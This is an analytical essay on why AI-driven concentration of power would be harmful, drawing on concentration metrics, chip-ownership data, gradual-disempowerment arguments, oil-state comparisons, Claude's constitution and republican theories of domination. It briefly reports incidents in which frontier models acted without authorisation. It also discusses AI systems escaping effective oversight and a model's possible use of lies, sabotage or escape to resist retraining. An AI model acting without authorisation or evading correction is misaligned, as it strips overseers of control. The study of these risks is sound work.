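# Why AI-driven concentration of power would be harmful

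## What is being concentrated, and what it means to call that a harm

Power becomes concentrated when control over wealth, institutions or force moves into fewer hands. Historians know this from monarchies, one-party states and industrial monopolies. Artificial intelligence has revived the subject because AI systems can do a growing share of the work that owners and rulers have needed other people to do, and because only a few companies can afford to build the best ones. AI governance researchers ask whether a handful of executives, officials or AI agents could come to control most of an economy's productive assets and make most of its important decisions. Political philosophers ask what would be wrong with that, especially if those few governed well.

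### Owning and deciding

Economic power can become concentrated in two ways. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) defines the consolidation of capital as larger pools of capital, more concentrated decision power over those pools, or both. Capital here means productive assets such as chips, data centres, AI models and company shares. Decision power is the authority to direct resources, whether or not one owns them, or to settle matters that affect other people. It can shift without a change in ownership, because owners can delegate their decisions to a human or AI agent.

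Suppose ten investors each own 10% of a fund. A common way to measure concentration is to square each share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal holders that would give the same concentration. Here each square is 0.01 and the ten add up to 0.1, so the effective number of deciders is 10. Now suppose nine of them delegate their votes to one agent, perhaps a fund manager or an AI system that they trust to invest better than they do. Everybody still owns 10%, but the agent casts 90% of the votes and the last investor 10%, so the effective number of deciders falls to 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

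Even 1.2 overstates the last investor's power. If the fund decides by simple majority, the agent wins every vote, and it would still do so with only six investors' votes, for which the formula gives 2.5. The formula also does not account for whether the nine investors can take their votes back. They keep some control if they can dismiss the agent tomorrow, but they have given up more than the formula suggests if they no longer understand its work well enough to know when to dismiss it. Ownership can also be more concentrated than control, as when a foundation owns all of a company but ten trustees with equal votes run it.

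Vincent and colleagues expect AI to increase both kinds of concentration because of the economics of information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero. Small producers have still earned a living from it, partly through intellectual property and partly because drawing useful conclusions from a mass of public material was slow, skilled work. AI makes that work cheap for everybody, so the advantage passes to whoever has the capital to act on the analysis. Investors would then do best to pool their money and leave it with a few agents, human or AI, who aim only at returns. Vincent and colleagues call the limit of this process a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or one, hold most financial, informational and market power.

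They argue from incentives and acknowledge that it has been an open question when larger funds outperform smaller ones. Their argument gives some reason to expect capital and decision power to concentrate together, but they don't estimate how strong the effect would be or how fast it would happen.

### Power over people

Philosophers distinguish "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", a relation between agents. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives image generators as an example of power to, because they let people with little artistic skill make attractive pictures. More power of this sort is usually welcome, so long as people do not use it to harm others, and the main question is who gets it. One agent has power over another when it can substantially affect the other's interests, options or beliefs and the other cannot do the same in return. An insurer that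 sets premiums by algorithm affects its customers' interests, a platform that removes a function changes its users' options, and a search company shapes beliefs by choosing what people find first.

One product can supply both the power to do things and power over other people. A chatbot gives its user the power to draft a contract. It also gives the company behind it some power over every user, because the company decides which requests the chatbot will refuse.

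Lazar measures power over others along three dimensions. Degree is how large and how reliable an effect one agent can have on another. His example is a car lease written as a "smart contract", a program that carries out its own penalty clauses. If the driver misses a payment, the car stops working until the money arrives, whereas the leasing company once had to rely on slow and uncertain debt collection. Even if the penalty is no harsher than before, it influences the driver more because it is certain. Scope is how much of a person's life the power reaches, and it grows as people do more things through the same systems. Concentration is how many people one agent has power over, as when Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk orders a change to the algorithm that selects what users of Facebook or Twitter see.

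Small effects on many people can add up to a lot of power. Someone who can shift each voter's likelihood of choosing a candidate by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter, but may still decide an evenly divided election.

Lazar measures concentration by how many people are subject to a power, whereas the fund example was about how many people exercise it. In a family firm with one owner and three employees, one person makes the decisions, but there is very little concentration of power in Lazar's sense. The worrying cases are those in which a few people hold power over many.

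The decider could be an AI system rather than a person. If the investors in the example can in practice direct their AI agent, the agent is a tool and they hold the power. But if the system acts on what it has itself learned, at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control, Lazar thinks the system may hold the power. For him, it is enough that the system can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible.

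### How concentrated AI is now

The chip market is the most concentrated part of the industry. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. By the formula from the fund example, an 83% share means the market has about 1.4 effective sellers, however the remaining 17% is divided. Nvidia's chips supply a smaller share of the world's total AI computing power, over 60% according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, partly because Google designs chips for its own use.

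Ownership of the installed chips is somewhat more spread out. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter, equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

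Stead and Hobbs give a higher figure, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone controlling over two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with the ownership data, since it would leave about 4% for Meta and Oracle combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that Meta's main AI laboratory alone used nearly 1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, around 5% of the world total. Meta rents some capacity from others, so the figures do not strictly contradict each other, but 71% for five companies is the safer number.

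As with the fund, the companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models, but they own very little of the hardware they run on. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably slightly more than Google DeepMind and more than any other frontier developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes all rented capacity to the chips' owners, so its estimates don't show that the likely largest user among frontier developers was renting. Developers that rent chips decide which models to train and how those models should behave, but the chips' owners can decide whether to renew the rental contracts.

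Frontier work does not use most of the capacity either. The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of a world total of about 20 million, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably goes elsewhere. Google and Meta, for instance, run large AI systems to choose advertisements and recommend content.

American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre shells rose from an average of 1.3% of GDP between 2009 and 2024 to 2.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Such sums keep most newcomers out of the frontier. They do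 not show that the leaders' shares of computing capacity are growing, because world capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year, and a company that only doubles its capacity in a year sees its share fall.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI already concentrates power. According to the report, the same few firms control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers, and organisations use the resulting systems on people who cannot opt out or get mistakes corrected. There is also evidence that power remains dispersed. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1% of it, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Cotra (2026) writes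 in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability, although she fears that a future leader could pull far ahead.

### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for something well beyond this. Their definition has three parts. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. They must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. And the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

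Nvidia's position meets the first condition at most. Its customers still vote, other companies design competing chips, and a competition authority can take it to court. Existing dictatorships do disempower people severely, and Stead and Hobbs stress that repressive regimes and economic inequality already cause deaths. But dictators have needed generals and officials who might desert them, rivals have overtaken their states, and they have eventually died. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and officials, a self-reinforcing lead in AI could keep rivals from catching up, and values built into AI systems could outlast the ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people would also lose leverage once institutions no longer needed their participation.

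Stead and Hobbs have worldwide disempowerment in mind, so a permanent AI-backed tyranny over one medium-sized country would fall short of their threshold. The term is best kept for the worst cases, but most objections to concentrated power apply well before that point. Entrenchment also takes away people's chance to correct the mistake.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. In three rounds in late 2025, they judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. On average, the experts put the chance that it leads to a catastrophic outcome at 18.0% (95% confidence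 interval 12.1 to 24.8) if governments and companies add no further safeguards, and at 11% if they make pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks. It was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of the experts, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

The 18% covers more than the chance of dictatorship. The category combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, and a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to a whole civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. An expert who foresaw a huge financial loss could therefore have given the same answer as one who foresaw permanent authoritarian rule. Participants rated only risks within their own expertise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers. They also found that participants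 disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes. Power centralisation is among the risks that have no historical base rate.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate implies a risk of 11 or 12%, plus any risk of the same outcome if they don't. The ranges are wide, and the figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

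nonplus estimates that most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. If that is right, figures on who owns the chips capture only part of the risk, since a head of government can command AI systems without owning a share in any of them.

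### What kind of harm

A probability does not explain why an outcome would be bad, and people who work on the problem often treat that part as obvious. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, admits that she is persuaded most by a combination of common sense and a dislike of the idea of a universe with one dominant actor, which she calls "very woolly". Intuitions like hers may well be sound, but they are hard to use against someone who offers a specific reason in favor of concentrating power, such as that a single controller could keep dangerous AI out of reckless hands. To weigh that reason, we need to know what the harm consists of.

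Some harms of concentrated power are instrumental, meaning they are bad results that the power produces. Vincent and colleagues mostly describe harms of this kind. Mass under-employment could cause political instability. If a few AI companies captured nearly all the value of information, other people would have less reason to produce any, and AI systems could get worse for lack of new material. The contest for dominance could also favour whoever was most willing to set safety aside. These are predictions, and evidence about how the powerful would behave can strengthen or weaken them.

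Other harms are non-instrumental, meaning that the wrong lies in the relation of power itself and remains even when the results are good. Two towns might have the same clean water at the same price. In the first, an elected council runs the waterworks. In the second, a private owner runs them as he likes, and happens to make every decision the council would have made. For someone who cares only about results, the only reason to prefer the first town is the risk that the owner will change. Anyone who thinks the second town's residents already have a complaint, even while the water is running and the price is fair, believes in a non-instrumental harm.

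This disagreement affects how one judges unused power. Stead and Hobbs write that power derived from AI causes harm only if someone uses it in a way that disempowers others. Some political philosophers would reply that the owner of the waterworks wrongs the town merely by being free to cut off its water.

Lazar argues that we shouldn't judge AI by its effects alone, such as whether it makes the worst-off better off or does more good than harm, because power over others also faces presumptive objections. He bases these on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. A presumptive objection counts against something, but other considerations can outweigh it. In some circumstances, people can also answer the objection, which leaves nothing to outweigh.

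Suppose a drought comes, and the owner of the waterworks rations water at once and saves lives that a slower council would have lost. The lives saved may outweigh the objection to his power, and he may have been right to act, but the residents still had no say. The objection would be answered if the town appointed him by vote, bound him to published rules and could dismiss him. Lazar likewise writes that good ends might override the objections to power, while only the right procedures in the hands of the right people can fully resolve them. If a company's AI were proven to make better decisions than public officials, the benefit could therefore be large enough to outweigh an objection to the company's power. It could not answer the objection, because the objection is not about the quality of the decisions.

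## Why the powerful have needed other people, and how AI could end that need

The private owner of a town's waterworks needs workers to close the valves if he wants to cut off the water, clerks to collect the bills, and police to keep angry residents out of the building. Most of these people live in the town and drink the same water. If he orders them to cut off a poor district, some may refuse, and he has to take that into account before he gives the order.

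All rulers and owners have depended on other people. Those who became enormously rich from land, railways and oil still had to use pay, persuasion or fear to get others to work for them. AI could end this dependence because it might do the work that people were able to refuse to do.

A ruler's dependence on people restrains him only when enough of them can withhold something he wants and bear the consequences. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers for almost everything, but this did not protect the workers, who could refuse only at the risk of torture or death.

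### What people could withhold

Business owners have needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Workers can strike or leave for a competitor, and because they spend what they earn, they can also boycott a company. If AI systems did the same work for less, a strike would cost the owner little, and people without wages would have little spending to withhold in a boycott.

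Governments have needed their citizens' money. No state can collect most of its taxes by force, so it relies on people paying more or less willingly, and taxpayers have been able to ask for a say in return. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings also gains when they are healthy and educated. If most revenue came instead from taxing the profits of a few AI companies, the government would have to keep those companies content, but a tax revolt by everyone else would barely reduce its revenue.

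Soldiers and police can refuse more directly. A government cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also disobey. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd needs 1,000 people to comply, and each has a 99% chance of complying, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If autonomous weapons cut the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because a real order can still succeed despite a few refusals and soldiers watch what their comrades do. But it shows that a ruler who needs fewer people is safer even if those people are no more obedient. AI surveillance would also weaken the threat of revolt, because the police could find the organisers before a protest began.

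Officials usually resist more quietly. They ask for the order in writing, delay, leak, resign or apply a harsh law gently. AI systems that processed benefits, permits and court filings would do none of this if they reliably obeyed their controllers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state could have less petty corruption and better services. Officials have also used their discretion to protect injustice, as when those in the American South obstructed court orders to desegregate schools. But a ruler who replaced officials with obedient AI would remove the obstruction that protects citizens along with the kind that harms them.

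### Losing several checks at once

Kulveit and colleagues combine these losses into a larger argument. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Once AI can do most tasks better or more cheaply, the dependence disappears and people's ability to steer weakens. Nobody has to plan this, because a company that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human analysts worries about a rival that has replaced them.

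In the milder version of the economic scenario, people grow richer through shares or a basic income but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable even as total output rises.

Ideas and customs have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities, which limited the damage. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and were also a large part of the audience, a harmful idea could keep spreading without any human community to sustain it. Rulers would also benefit, because they would no longer need teachers, priests and journalists to spread their version of events.

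Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct another, such as having the state make up for what people lose in the economy, can shift the problem from one to the other. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everybody a generous basic income from a tax on AI companies. Households can pay their bills again, but they now depend on the government's payments while it no longer needs their taxes, so it has gained leverage over them. Likewise, a government with enough authority to shield people from manipulative AI content has some control over what they read. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend part of the profit on lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

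Each of these steps is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues offer a mechanism and some historical parallels rather than a measured trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario, among others, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash or a public backlash could well interrupt it. That would be a strong objection to the prediction that humanity ends up permanently powerless, but a weaker one to the individual steps, because a state that had automated only its police would already be harder to resist.

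The argument also doesn't show that power would end up with a few people. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems that nobody can effectively oversee. The nominal owners of those systems would then lose control along with everyone else. A small group could rule only if it kept control of the systems that replaced its subordinates.

### What oil states suggest

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any work a person can, would remove powerful actors' incentive to invest in ordinary people. They expect companies to stop hiring for junior posts and then lay people off from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago argued that education and jobs are partly investments that the powerful make because they get a return.

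Rentier states offer a comparison, because they live on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes. Nineteenth-century Peru, for example, treated its income from guano as permanent and abolished other taxes. Many resource-rich states have done worse for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

Political scientists have looked for the same pattern in systems of government. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule. He tested three explanations and found some evidence for each. Oil governments can tax lightly and buy support, they can afford larger security forces, and their citizens are slower to move into the educated, specialised jobs that help people organise. All three have counterparts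 in a state that gets its income from AI.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries can mislead, because those with oil may differ in other ways that also favour dictatorship. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with a turn to authoritarian rule. In some of their tests it was associated with more democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil wealth began to hinder transitions to democracy only after governments seized control of it in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit.

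The economic side of the curse is disputed too. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in the 1990s that economies heavily reliant on resource exports had grown more slowly. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), found that the damage depended on weak institutions. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, is the usual example of a country that escaped, and Congo of one that didn't. A commenter on the intelligence curse essays fairly objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

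If Andersen and Ross are right, oil has mostly helped existing autocrats stay in power rather than turning democracies into dictatorships. This suggests that AI revenue would be most dangerous where rulers already answer to nobody. But as long as AI profits go mainly to private companies that governments tax lightly, those companies, not governments, have a rentier's independence.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make the resource curse milder or worse. Oil keeps much of its value while it stays in the ground, but an AI model loses value when a competitor releases a better one, so its owner has to keep investing. That investment could go into chips and power stations, however, and bring ordinary people very little. Oil states have also still needed human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace, so the oil record is weak evidence about the most extreme case. Carvalho (2025), in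 *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats an AGI that concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely extreme, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. That seems sensible, because the argument gives a reason to expect worse incentives but doesn't show how likely the worst result is.

### Could an AI system refuse instead?

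If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, perhaps they could also refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic has adopted this idea in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the values and conduct it wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as "one (perhaps many) of the 'many hands'" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally required. It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks for that help.

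The constitution gives Claude three main questions for judging whether a use or pursuit of power is legitimate: whether someone is gaining power by methods widely seen as fair, whether the power stays subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. The prohibition on helping with illegitimate power grabs is absolute only in severe and flagrant cases. In other cases Claude has to use judgement, because ordinary business and politics also involve seeking advantage. The prohibition mainly covers Claude's own actions, so Claude must not help with a coup but is not required to stop one.

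An AI model's refusal could in some ways be firmer than a human's, because nobody can threaten a model's children or bribe it with a house. But a ruler with 1,000 soldiers has to overcome each soldier's conscience, whereas copies of one model share the same training, so anyone who can change that training can change them all.

The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify whether an AI system's values are good, and a system with bad values that resisted correction could be catastrophic. Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but if Anthropic then decided through its official processes to train a version that would not decline, Claude should not use lies, sabotage or escape to prevent it. Claude owes no such cooperation to thieves who steal the model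 or to a faction inside the company that bypasses those processes.

The safeguard therefore works better against a thief or a rogue executive than against the company acting by its own rules. Anthropic acknowledges the general danger when it writes that whether a fully obedient AI behaves well would depend on the people at the top. It has internal mechanisms meant to stop its official channels from misusing Claude, and it hopes to make them easier for outsiders to trust. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the US Constitution is powerful partly because it is hard to amend. Anthropic can amend Claude's constitution without the approval of a legislature or voters.

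*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, raises a more immediate problem. It argues that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense, where a right to refuse like a soldier's would matter most. When the department demanded access for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, the people running Anthropic, not Claude, refused to allow uses including fully autonomous weapons.

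An AI system's refusal can substitute for a human's only against someone who cannot retrain the system. It would still slow down people who can, because retraining a frontier model takes time and skilled staff, who might object or tell the press.

### How much employees can still refuse

The staff of frontier AI developers should have more leverage than most workers, because few people can do their jobs. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The threat worked because nearly all the employees joined it and Microsoft was ready to hire them. But it also strengthened Altman against the board that was supposed to supervise him, so employees' leverage doesn't always disperse power.

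In 2026 employees used their leverage to push for safety, with less success. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He kept his job, which is evidence of real freedom to speak.

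Freedom to speak did not give people control over the companies' plans. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without authorisation, partly because of the growing concern. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

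David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures. It had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, but KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) does not attribute the delay to his criticism. Employers have leverage too. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, although nothing connects that to Robinson's departure.

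Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety work does not slow the race enough and can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and decided to do their own part as safely as they could.

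One resignation does little harm to a company that can hire a replacement. A thousand at once would hurt it badly, but the people who resign over safety are also the most likely to object to a dangerous order later, so if they leave gradually, the remaining staff could be more compliant. Former employees can keep some influence if they move somewhere that can use what they know. Joe Benton, for instance, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. If so, pressure on one company will achieve less than pressure on all of them together, and the July letter, with signatories at several companies, was the more promising tactic.

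These employees can still embarrass a company and perhaps delay it, and together they could probably stop it. They will have less leverage if AI takes over AI research, which they are helping the companies try to achieve.

### Slow institutions, voters and pensioners

All of this assumes that AI will replace people throughout the economy and the state. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that this will happen quickly. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. A new drug must still go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers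 clearly rejected the results. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that electricity and the internet are better comparisons for AI than a separate, superintelligent species.

This is a good objection to short timetables, and people with leverage can use the extra years to secure their position in law. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process. Many of the obstacles that slow AI down are also the people who can refuse, such as the official who insists on reading the file. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every such obstacle, and they call for serious reform of institutions as well as for using them as a source of stability. But a reform that removes a pointless delay may also remove somebody's chance to object. A ruler also doesn't have to wait for the whole economy to adapt, since he could automate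 his police and intelligence service first.

Another reply is that voters would keep their legal power after losing their economic power. Parliament could still tax AI companies, and a government that lost an election would still have to leave office. Norway is partial evidence for this, since oil revenue did not end its democracy. But a vote works because other people act on it. Officials count the ballots, judges enforce the result, and soldiers refuse to help a defeated president who won't leave. Norway kept these people, along with a working population that paid taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. The reply therefore holds as long as election results are carried out by people, or by AI systems that a sitting government cannot quietly retrain. Otherwise, the right to vote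 would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI systems.

Pensioners seem to show that people can have political influence without being economically useful. Most do no paid work and cannot go on strike, yet governments court them. Britain's "triple lock", for example, promises to raise the state pension each year in line with prices, earnings or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Unemployed citizens would therefore not automatically lose all their influence.

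But pensioners live among workers who love them, expect to grow old themselves and would be furious if the government stopped paying pensions. Many also own homes and savings that depend on the same courts as everyone else's property. Pensioners' influence shows that a minority who don't work can do well in a society that still needs most of its people. If almost nobody's work were needed, a closer comparison might be the citizens of Qatar, who receive generous benefits from gas revenue and have little say over who governs them.

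## Living under a power that need not answer to you

A government that no longer needed its citizens might still pay everyone a good income, leave them alone and never imprison a critic. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks these citizens would still be unfree, because everything they had would depend on the government's continued generosity.

### The kindly master

Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him, never gives him an unwelcome order and lets him come and go as he likes. On the view that Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free so long as nobody obstructs them, so this slave seems about as free as anyone. Pettit rejects this conclusion because the master could change his mind tomorrow, and the slave knows it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) points out that a slave in this position will probably adjust his behaviour to suit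 his master, who then controls him without doing anything.

Pettit calls the kind of freedom the slave lacks "non-domination". Philosophers call this idea republican because it comes from an old tradition of thought about republics. Sparrow (2023) explains in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that, for Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other would otherwise make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A master who considers his slave's welfare still has arbitrary power, because nothing would happen to him if he stopped.

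Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, adds that domination is greater the harder it is to leave. A shopkeeper who can turn customers away on a whim has little power over them if there are nine other shops in the street, whereas a slave cannot leave at all.

Not all interference is domination. In another of Pettit's examples, an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard, because the friend is doing what the alcoholic wants. Pettit thinks taxes and speed limits also leave citizens free if those citizens control the government that imposes them and can effectively contest its decisions. He also proposes an "eyeball test" of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

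### When hierarchy is itself the wrong

Social equality is the second of Lazar's three presumptive objections to power over others, after individual freedom. He takes the idea from Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, relational egalitarians who think equality is mainly about how people stand in relation to one another, and only secondarily about how much each of them has. A surgeon and a cleaner with very different incomes can still be equals if they have the same basic rights, access to the courts and opportunity to influence the rules they live under. Two people are not equals when one has power over the other, however politely the more powerful one behaves.

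This objection can still apply when the objection from freedom no longer does. If a court forced the kindly master to give his slave everything the slave's interests required, the slave would no longer have to worry about the master's moods. But he would still be a subordinate in the master's house, with no part in making its rules.

Lazar's third objection is that power over others can undermine collective self-determination, which requires enough people to actually shape society's rules according to their values. An equal opportunity to shape those rules is enough for social equality, even if people don't use it. A country in which everyone could vote but nobody did would therefore meet the requirement for social equality without achieving collective self-determination.

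Good results cannot fully answer any of these objections, so Lazar applies three tests to power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who uses it. Suppose a chatbot refuses to make a picture of a celebrity. The refusal passes the "what" test if it serves a good purpose, such as preventing fake photographs. To pass the "how" test, the company must treat similar requests alike, tell users who want to know why it refused, and let them appeal, and somebody must be able to dismiss executives who persistently misuse their power. The refusal passes the "who" test if the people who wrote the rule had the authority to write it, which matters most when a company settles a public question.

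A company could have an excellent rule about celebrity pictures and still fail the other two tests. Lazar thinks AI companies often fail them, because they apply vague terms of service automatically and offer no recourse. The companies say they are aligning the model with human values. Lazar accepts that this is partly true, but says they are also using the model to govern their users.

### Depending on a few AI providers

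Hamilton applies Pettit's conditions to the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. The same steps work for companies that supply AI models.

These companies can interfere by closing a customer's account, changing what a model will do or withdrawing it altogether. Hamilton gives the example of Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would stand for mayor. OpenAI blocked his access to end the campaign. Hamilton accepts that the decision may have been reasonable, but the voters had no part in it.

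It is less clear whether anything forces providers to respect their users' interests. They have to obey the law and keep their contracts, and they lose money if customers leave. But competition makes a company care about what keeps people using its product, which may not be good for them. Hamilton cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected proposals to limit the spread of inflammatory posts on Facebook because he feared they would hurt profits. Hamilton also credits technology companies with giving users some "antipower", Pettit's word for a means of controlling those with power over you. Apple, for instance, lets people ask an app not to track them. This does protect users, but a company that grants such protection voluntarily can usually take it away.

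Hamilton argues that being free to leave doesn't protect dissatisfied users enough, because leaving can be extremely hard. Someone who wanted to avoid Google's data collection would almost have to give up the internet, even at work. He adds that people who leave are still affected by what happens to everyone else, because they live under politicians whom the remaining users helped to elect. AI can also affect people who don't use it themselves. A person who has never opened a chatbot may still apply for a loan from a bank that uses one company's model to assess applicants.

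Hamilton sometimes stretches the idea of domination too far. He counts it as domination when a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise, because the man has to plan around an algorithm. But Hamilton also accepts Pettit's view that interference is unjust only if somebody more or less intends to make another person's choices worse, and nobody at the advertising company is trying to spoil the surprise. The idea applies better when somebody can decide to cut a person off.

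### Nineteen days without Fable 5

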